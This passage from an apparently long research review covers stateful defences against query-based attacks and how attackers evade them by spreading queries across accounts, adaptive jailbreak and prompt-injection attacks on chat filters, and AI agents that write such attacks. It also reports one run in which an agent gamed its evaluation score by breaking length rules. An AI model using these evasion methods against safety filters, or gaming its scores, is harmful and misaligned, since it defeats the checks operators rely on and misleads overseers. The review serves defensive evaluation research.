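| HopSkipJump, ImageNet | 0% | 0% | 50% | 27,620 |

NES needs about 900 queries per CIFAR-10 image without a defence. Blacklight added roughly 600 more, which cost the attacker less than a dollar at commercial prices. The largest extra cost was about $18, for HopSkipJump on ImageNet.

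To get past the 2019 detector, attackers only had to adjust the number of accounts they used. The Square attack took 67 queries and two accounts on average, and SurFree took 146 queries and three accounts. Both attacks succeed if the model gives any wrong label, which is easier than making it give a chosen label, as the 2019 tests required. But NES, which aimed for a chosen label, still needed only 18 accounts.

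When Feng and colleagues made Blacklight stricter by raising its similarity threshold, the false positive rate rose from 0.2% to 0.9%, and every tuned attack still succeeded more than 63% of the time. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) derives upper limits on the detection rates of such defences and argues that the trade-off between detection and false positives is fundamental.

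### What a flagged query costs

Those dollar figures treat all queries alike. On a service that screens for forbidden content, a harmless upload costs almost nothing, while a blocked one may lead to throttling, suspension or human review. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, therefore price an attack as

cost = Q_total · c₀ + Q_flagged · c_flagged

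where Q_total is the number of queries, Q_flagged is the number that the service blocks, c₀ is the basic cost of any query, and c_flagged is the extra cost of a blocked one.

If a service closes an account after 20 flagged queries, an attack with 2,000 flagged queries needs 100 accounts. If each account costs $5 to set up, the accounts cost $500. If half the attack's queries are flagged, it sends 4,000 in total, which would cost $6 at $1.50 per thousand. A second attack that sent 10,000 queries but had only 1,000 flagged would cost $15 for queries and $250 for accounts. The second attack would look worse in most research papers, which count total queries, but it would cost the attacker about half as much.

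Existing label-only attacks do badly by this measure because they keep testing both sides of the decision boundary. Debenedetti and colleagues tested them on ImageNet, counting each picture's original label as the forbidden one, and found that at least half of each attack's queries were flagged. HopSkipJump had 953 of its 1,752 queries flagged, and the Boundary Attack had 84%. The researchers redesigned several attacks to approach the boundary from the permitted side, so that fewer queries cross it. This reduced flagged queries by a factor of 1.5 to 7.3 but required more queries overall.

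They also tested a redesigned version of the RayS attack on a commercial detector of sexual images. The original needed 225 queries to reach a given level of distortion, and 172 of them were flagged. The redesigned version needed 311, with 79 flagged. Meta's published policy restricts an account for a day after seven violations, so under a similar policy the attacker would need 12 accounts instead of 25. The tradeoff was much worse for HopSkipJump on ImageNet, where the redesign saved about 340 flagged queries but added over a million others. That makes sense only if a flagged query is thousands of times worse for the attacker than an ordinary one.

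*Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) adds that a few hundred flagged queries are more than enough to alert a defender. That is true if someone connects the queries, which is harder when the attacker spreads them across accounts.

### Grouping prompts by meaning

Near-identical pictures are rare among ordinary uploads, but many harmless users ask a chatbot almost the same question. An attacker can also reword a prompt completely without changing its meaning. A stateful defence for text therefore has to compare the meanings of prompts, then decide whether a group of similar ones is an attack.

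Feng and colleagues ran an early test of Blacklight on a film-review classifier. Blacklight reduced the success rate of a synonym-swapping attack from 100% to zero. Their first attempt to tune the attack raised the rate to 78%, changing 20% of the words on average.

Sabolić, Basani and colleagues (2026), in *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking*, studied a defence for chat prompts whose design other researchers had developed to catch harmful tasks split across accounts. One language model screens each prompt individually. The system also converts each prompt into a list of numbers representing its meaning and adds it to the group whose average is most similar, or starts a new group if none is close enough. When a group reaches five prompts, a second language model judges a sample of them together. If the second model finds an attack, the system blocks every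 later prompt that falls into that group.

They tested PAIR and Boundary Point Jailbreaking (BPJ), an automated attack that learns only whether the filter blocked each query. The table gives the share of 35 harmful requests that each attack got past the defence:

| Attack | Prompts judged singly | Groups judged too | Attack spreads its prompts across groups | Attack misleads the group judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
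| BPJ | 77% | 0% | 97% | 100% |
| PAIR | 80% | 9% | 100% | 100% |

The third column shows a real gain against attackers who do not adapt. The first adaptive attack surrounds each prompt with different harmless text, so the groups stay too small for the second model to read. It succeeded at least 89% of the time even when the attacker predicted the groups with a different model from the defender's. The other adaptive attack adds text, prepared on a surrogate model, that makes the second model judge the group harmless. Both succeeded more often than the original attacks had against the single-prompt filter, probably because the added text also helped them get past that filter.

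In these tests, a blocked prompt had no further consequences. The defence ignored account information, and BPJ could send up to 250,000 queries per request. Sabolić and colleagues show that an attacker can get past this kind of grouping, but they do not show how many accounts the attacker would lose in the process.

### Suspensions, rate limits and faster updates

The best indication of that cost comes from *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford. Developing the attack took 660,000 queries against Anthropic's classifiers, costing $330, and 800,000 against OpenAI's input filter for GPT-5, costing $210. But the researchers used accounts exempt from bans, and they write that repeated flags on standard accounts would probably lead to a ban. If one in ten queries against Anthropic's classifiers had raised a flag, and Anthropic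 had banned each account after 20 flags, the attack would have needed 3,300 accounts. Setting those up would probably have cost far more than $330.

These numbers are illustrative, since the paper doesn't measure how quickly either company would act, but they suggest that suspending accounts can deter this kind of attack much more than query prices do. The paper recommends monitoring queries in batches. But an attacker has to pay for the search only once. The resulting text also worked on questions it had not been optimised for, so the attacker could reuse it from a new account or share it.

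A rate limit mainly slows the attacker down. At 60 queries a minute, 660,000 queries would take nearly eight days from one account, but less than a day from ten. Limits work better when extra accounts are hard to open, for example because each one requires a phone number or a valid credit card.

Besides hiding the filter's score, a service can hide when it detected an attack. Chen and colleagues suggest closing accounts only at preset query counts, so that the attacker can't tell which query triggered detection. If the counts are closely spaced, the delay gives the attacker at most 10% more queries.

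Once a monitor has found an attack, the developer can add it to the filter's training data or to a library of known attacks. The faster the update, the less time the attack is useful. An attack that costs $1,000 to develop costs $10 a day if it works for 100 days, but $500 a day if the developer blocks it after two. The update has to cover variations as well as the exact text, or a small change will make the attack work again. GuardrailAgent learned quickly from examples, but the attackers in its tests did not adapt to the updates, so it is unclear how long each update would work against attackers who did.

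### Attacks it cannot see and users it blocks by mistake

Attackers can evade a query monitor by preparing an image on their own computers, using a surrogate model, and submitting it once, which leaves no sequence of queries to detect. Chen and colleagues therefore combined their detector with a classifier trained on adversarial images from other models. This cut the success rate of a simple transfer attack from 73.8% to 14.4%, about the same as the new classifier's error rate on ordinary images (14.6%, up from 7.8%).

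Attackers can also buy or steal accounts. A stolen account may have years of normal use behind it, and suspending it punishes its owner. Similarly, if a company gives thousands of customers access to a model through one account, a single attacker among them could get the service suspended for everyone.

Even a low false positive rate is a problem when the penalty is losing an account, because a user's chance of being wrongly flagged at least once grows with every upload. The risk also depends on what people upload. Successive video frames, for example, could closely resemble an attacker's queries.

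Keeping a history of queries also creates a privacy risk. Image defences can limit this risk by storing encodings or hashes instead of pictures. This is harder for a language-model service whose monitor has to read groups of prompts, because the service must keep the text, including prompts from people who have done nothing wrong.

In Sabolić and colleagues' tests, adding the group check raised the share of harmless prompts blocked from 0.35% to 3.5%. Attackers can make this worse by mixing harmful requests with ordinary questions on a popular topic, so that the system blocks the whole group, including other people's questions on that topic. With 250 queries, 0.1% of all traffic, the researchers raised the share of harmless prompts blocked by another 5.2 percentage points. If that increase applied to all the traffic, each of the attacker's queries would have caused the system to block about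 50 harmless ones.

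## How to test a defence against an attacker who adapts

An attack on a defended model can fail because the defence works or because the attack was badly designed, and researchers testing their own defence often can't tell which. By 2020 nearly every paper proposing a defence against adversarial images included an attack described as adaptive, up from about a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report this improvement in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, but still break thirteen recent defences.

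### Signs that the gradients are misleading

Athalye and colleagues list five results that should not occur if a white-box attack is working properly:

| Test result | Why it is suspicious | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| A single-step attack beats an iterative one | The iterative attack could take the same step and then improve on it | The search is probably stuck in a local optimum |
| A black-box attack beats a white-box one | A white-box attacker can run any black-box attack too | The gradients are no help, or point the wrong way |
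| Unlimited changes don't reach 100% success | The attacker could replace the whole picture | The attack itself is faulty |
| Random search finds adversarial images that gradients miss | A guided search should do better than chance | Adversarial images are nearby, but the gradients don't lead there |
| A much larger budget brings no more success | Every image allowed before is still allowed | The attack can't use the extra room |

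One of the thirteen defences, which combined many yes-or-no classifiers, showed the third sign. Its designers reported nearly 40% accuracy at an L∞ budget of 0.5, on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. A budget that large lets an attacker turn every picture into the same plain grey, so with ten equally common classes no classifier can be right more than about 10% of the time. The designers noticed only that accuracy fell as the budget grew, and took this as evidence that their gradients were sound.

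The code applied a chain of exponentials and logarithms whose rounding errors ruined the gradients. Tramèr and colleagues removed the unnecessary steps and used a better loss, which cut accuracy below 20% at a normal budget. They then targeted each of the nine wrong labels in turn, from five random starting points, and kept any successful input found along the way. Accuracy fell below 5%, compared with 57% in the original paper.

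A warning sign can have an unexpected cause. Against another defence, thousands of random perturbations cut accuracy on handwritten digits below 50%. The defence was so random that it misclassified 5% to 10% of unaltered digits on each run, so an attacker could resubmit the same image until the defence misclassified it.

Tramèr and colleagues became suspicious when two loss functions that normally perform alike gave attack success rates of 8.5% and 32%. The defence designers' attack code had left out the step that takes the sign of the gradient. Without that step, the attack barely changed the input when the classifier was confident, because the gradient could be 100,000 times smaller than when the classifier was unsure.

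### How thirteen defences fell

Tramèr and colleagues chose the defences from three leading conferences to cover a range of ideas, and published the result for every one they chose. In the last column, the figure before an arrow is the original paper's result or a close reproduction of it. Accuracy figures are for CIFAR-10:

| Defence | How it works | What the new attack did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
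| k-Winners-Take-All | Keeps only the largest activations in each layer | Averaged gradients at 20,000 nearby points | Accuracy 50% → 0.2% |
| The Odds are Odd | Detects images whose scores change under noise | Imitated the scores of a real image | Detection 71% → 0% |
| Generative classifier | Classifies by reconstruction and rejects odd outputs | Imitated the inner features of a real image | Always succeeded |
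| Sparse Fourier transform | Compresses images of digits | Computed gradients through the compression | Needed about 15 changed pixels, as with no defence |
| Max-Mahalanobis loss | Trains the classifier with a different loss | Used a loss that matched the classifier's decision rule | Accuracy 24% → under 0.5% |
| Error-correcting codes | Combines yes-or-no classifiers | Removed the unstable calculations | Accuracy 57% → under 5% |
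| Ensemble diversity | Combines deliberately different classifiers | Took more and larger steps, then added a second type of attack | Accuracy 48% → 0% |
| EMPIR | Combines classifiers of different numerical precision | Attacked their average output | Accuracy 13.5% → 1.5%, with a smaller budget |
| Temporal dependency | Compares transcripts of part and all of a recording | Fooled the full recording and three partial ones together | Always succeeded, with distortion of 46 instead of 41 |
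| Mixup inference | Blends each image with random others | Averaged gradients through the blending | Accuracy 57% → 44% |
| ME-Net | Deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image | Combined BPDA with EOT | Accuracy 35% → 15% |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training | Uses one adversarially trained detector per class | Aimed at each wrong class separately | Accuracy 30% → 11% |
| Turning a Weakness into a Strength | Checks how easily noise or an attack changes the label | Blended the original with a confident adversarial image | Accuracy 0%, none detected |

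None of this required new techniques. Most of the original papers had tested an adaptive attack, but often one borrowed from an earlier break or one with a poorly chosen loss. The asymmetrical defence, for example, was tested with an attack meant to raise the highest score among the detectors for the wrong classes. Raising every detector's score equally achieves this but leaves the label unchanged. The loss was therefore not "consistent", the term Tramèr and colleagues use for a loss where a better value always means a stronger attack.

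Some systems kept some accuracy under attack, but seldom because of the defence. Mixup inference was about as accurate under attack as its underlying classifier without the blending (42.5%). ME-Net's classifier kept about 10% accuracy even without the preprocessor, apparently because training on damaged images had made it slightly robust. With adversarial training added, ME-Net kept 32% accuracy, less than the 40% or more that adversarial training achieves alone.

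One reason to stop testing is that strengthening the attack barely improves it. For the asymmetrical defence, doubling the number of steps and using ten random starts lowered accuracy by only one more percentage point. The defence was also simple and showed no sign of misleading gradients, so Tramèr and colleagues thought a much better attack was unlikely, though they could not prove it.

### One detector from hypothesis to result

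The Odds are Odd, a detector from 2019, assumes that random noise disturbs a classifier's answer more on adversarial images than on ordinary ones. Let the "lead" be the raw score of the class the classifier chose minus that of a rival class. The detector computes

T(x) = lead on x − average lead on noisy copies of x

and rejects the image if T exceeds a threshold for any rival.

Standard attacks fail because noise reduces their lead by more than it reduces an ordinary photograph's. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a photograph has a lead of 8 and noise reduces it to 6, so T, the drop in the lead, is 2. An attack that maximises the classifier's confidence might produce a lead of 30, which noise reduces to 12, so T is 18. An attack that looks for the smallest possible change stops just past the decision boundary, with a lead of 0.1. Noise then puts the original class 5 ahead, so T is 5.1.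 A threshold of 4 would catch both attacks and pass the photograph.

The designers had also tried an attack that used EOT to keep the image misclassified when noise was added. The attack still pushed the classifier's confidence abnormally high, so most of its images were easy to detect.

Tramèr and colleagues' hypothesis was that an adversarial image would pass if its lead were normal both with and without noise. They could have added a penalty for T to the usual loss, but then they would have had to balance several terms. Instead, they took a real photograph x_t from another class and minimised

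‖z(x′) − z(x_t)‖²

where z is the full list of raw scores. If the scores match, the classifier gives x′ the label of the other photograph, with the confidence it would have in a real one. A single term therefore deals with both the label and the abnormal confidence.

This attack always fooled the classifier, and the detector caught 17% of the images. A slower version of the detector that used ten kinds of noise caught only 10%, because it needed looser thresholds to avoid extra false alarms. Tramèr and colleagues then averaged the same loss over random noise. The new attack still fooled the classifier every time, and the detector caught none of the images, so it flagged them less often than it flagged ordinary photographs.

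Both teams had used EOT, but only the second had paired it with a suitable loss. The attack may not work on a version of the detector with an adversarially trained classifier, because matching another photograph's scores is then hard. Tramèr and colleagues left that combination as an open problem. They also advise against reusing their attacks as templates, because a designer can always build a weak defence that stops one particular attack.

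### Why language models are harder to test

Judging whether a jailbreak succeeded is harder than checking a classifier's label, because a chatbot's answer may be partly harmful, too vague to use, or false. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, describe problems with using a language model to judge such answers. Many judges count any answer that isn't a refusal as a success for the attacker, even if it is harmless. An adversarial input may also cause the judge to mark a successful attack as a failure. And if a defence filters replies with a model similar to the judge, the two will tend to miss the same harmful answers, so a defence that used the judge itself as its filter would get a perfect score.

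Small error rates matter in large tests. If a judge wrongly reports success in 1% of failed attempts, 100,000 failures produce 1,000 false successes. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) covered hundreds of thousands of attempts and had three models vote again on every apparent success. This removes false successes, but it can't recover real ones that the first judge missed.

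Prompt injection is easier to score when the attacker wants a specific action. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, gave agents 100 tasks and tried to make them call a tool unrelated to the task. A program compares each call with the intended one, giving 0.4 points for the right tool and up to 0.6 more for the right arguments. An attack succeeds only if it scores above 0.99. The unrelated calls are mostly harmless, such as logging someone's vital signs during a task about booking a tutor, so a model can't pass the test merely by recognising that an action is dangerous.

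Automated attacks are also less reliable against text defences than against image defences. Nasr and colleagues point out that gradient algorithms, which need little compute, beat any human at attacking image models, whereas people devise the best attacks in most of computer security. Rando and colleagues observed in 2025 that people were still better than programs at attacking language models. The failure of an automated attack is therefore weaker evidence of robustness for a text defence than for an image defence.

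A fixed set of attack prompts soon becomes too easy a test. Kurakin and colleagues report that the standard injection sets had stopped working on leading models by mid-2025. By autumn 2026, attacks saved from a large human competition worked less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models and some Claude models. Adaptive tests are hard to repeat, because companies change their models without notice and most researchers withhold their attack programs to prevent misuse. Kurakin and colleagues found only one adaptive attacker they could reproduce, and it rarely succeeded even on older models.

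*AutoPI* (2026) argues that an adaptive test can overstate a defence's robustness if it leaves out a whole technique for writing injections, even if it adapts well within the techniques it includes.

### Reporting casual and persistent attackers together

A worst-case test can make a useful filter look worthless. Suppose a service receives 1,000 attacks a day that would all work without a filter. People copy 990 of them from published lists, and a skilled attacker adapts the other ten. If the filter stops 95% of the copied attacks and 10% of the adapted ones, about 59 get through instead of 1,000. In a test that used only adapted attacks, 90% would get through.

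Which result matters more depends on the harm. This filter greatly helps an operator who wants to reduce total abusive text, but hardly helps one who wants to keep weapons instructions from a determined expert. Rando and colleagues acknowledge the view that defences which only make success less likely may be good enough in practice. Tramèr and colleagues would put static tests in an appendix because, they argue, stopping an attacker who ignores the defence is not hard. That is sensible for a paper claiming white-box robustness, but an operator deciding whether to install a filter needs both results and the false positive rate.

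Another way to report both is to show how success grows with the number of attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives such figures from the security firm Gray Swan, which used strong prompt injections:

| Attempts allowed | Measured success | Expected if all attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% |

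The first row is closest to the risk from an attacker who tries once and gives up, and the last row is closest to the risk from a persistent one. The last column is calculated from the first row. Measured success grows more slowly than the calculated values, which suggests that some targets are much harder to attack than others, a difference that a single average would hide.

### Agents that write the attack

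Tramèr and colleagues argued in 2020 that no automated tool could replace an attack designed by hand. AutoAttack, the best tool at the time, had been run on four of the thirteen defences they attacked. On two of those four, it succeeded only partly, while their own attacks succeeded completely. It also couldn't be applied directly to detectors.

In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether language-model agents could do this work. They collected 51 working implementations of published image defences and 24 simplified ones from a self-study course. An agent receives the code and 1,000 images, and must write a program that alters the images by no more than a fixed amount. A defence counts as broken if accuracy falls to less than half its original level, so the test needs no judge.

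The agent works in four stages. The numbers show how many of the 51 published defences Claude 3.7 Sonnet got through each stage in the first version of the paper:

1. Run the defended classifier on an image (31).
2. Make it possible to compute gradients through the whole system (22).
3. Carry out a single-step attack (13).
4. Extend this to an iterative attack that works (11).

Most failures came before any attack began. No agent broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of the TensorFlow software library, because the agents kept calling functions that version lacked. Some failures were conceptual, and the agents never found the right fix when a defence had obfuscated gradients.

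The final version of the paper has higher scores:

| Attacker | Simplified defences broken | Published defences broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Best combination of agents | 87% | 37% |

The two Claude models did almost equally well on tidy code, but the newer one broke more than twice as many of the published defences. In the first version, Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost $0.51 per defence, or roughly $4 for each published defence it broke. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so these scores probably understate what current agents can do.

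Agents can also devise new attack algorithms. *Claudini* (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 more than 30 published methods of the same type as GCG, and had it repeatedly write a new method, test it and study the result. One target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open OpenAI model that filters messages by judging whether they break a given policy. On 40 harmful requests that the agent had not seen, the best published method got 48% past the filter, while the agent's best methods from two separate runs got 75% and 80% past it. The test did not measure whether a model behind the filter would have answered.

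The agent developed other methods on small, unrelated models that also worked on Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist prompt injection. The best one made Meta-SecAlign-70B output a chosen word 100% of the time, compared with 82% for the best published method after automatic tuning. Most of the gains came from combining and tuning known ideas, and the agent did much worse when it started with GCG alone. All these attacks need white-box access.

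In one run, once the agent stopped finding real improvements, it began gaming the score, for instance by making the suffix longer than the rules allowed. Testing on new requests exposed these tricks because they did not help there. *Claudini* proposes that any new defence should, at a minimum, be tested against attacks by such agents.

In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) trained an OpenAI model to write prompt injections by having it attack other models that were learning to resist. The attacker needs no gradients from its target. It found more successful attacks than human testers did and reliably broke OpenAI's models up to GPT-5.5. OpenAI then used it to train GPT-5.6 to resist injections. Training the attacker took as much computation as some of the company's largest reinforcement-learning runs, so few others could do the same.

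Kurakin and colleagues' attacker needs no special training. It is a swarm of agents that share notes and their best attempts, working in teams that each start with a different strategy. The swarm succeeded even against models that had seemed robust on public tests, and every target resisted less when a more capable model ran the swarm. The researchers tested Gemini with its external defences switched off, so the results don't show how well an input filter would have worked.

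These results suggest that adapting an attack is getting easier. In 2020 it took an expert's time, but an agent can now do much of the work, and anyone who can use a better general-purpose model gets a better attacker without training one. Reports should therefore give the test date and the attacking model's name with any robustness figure, and defenders should repeat the test as stronger models appear.
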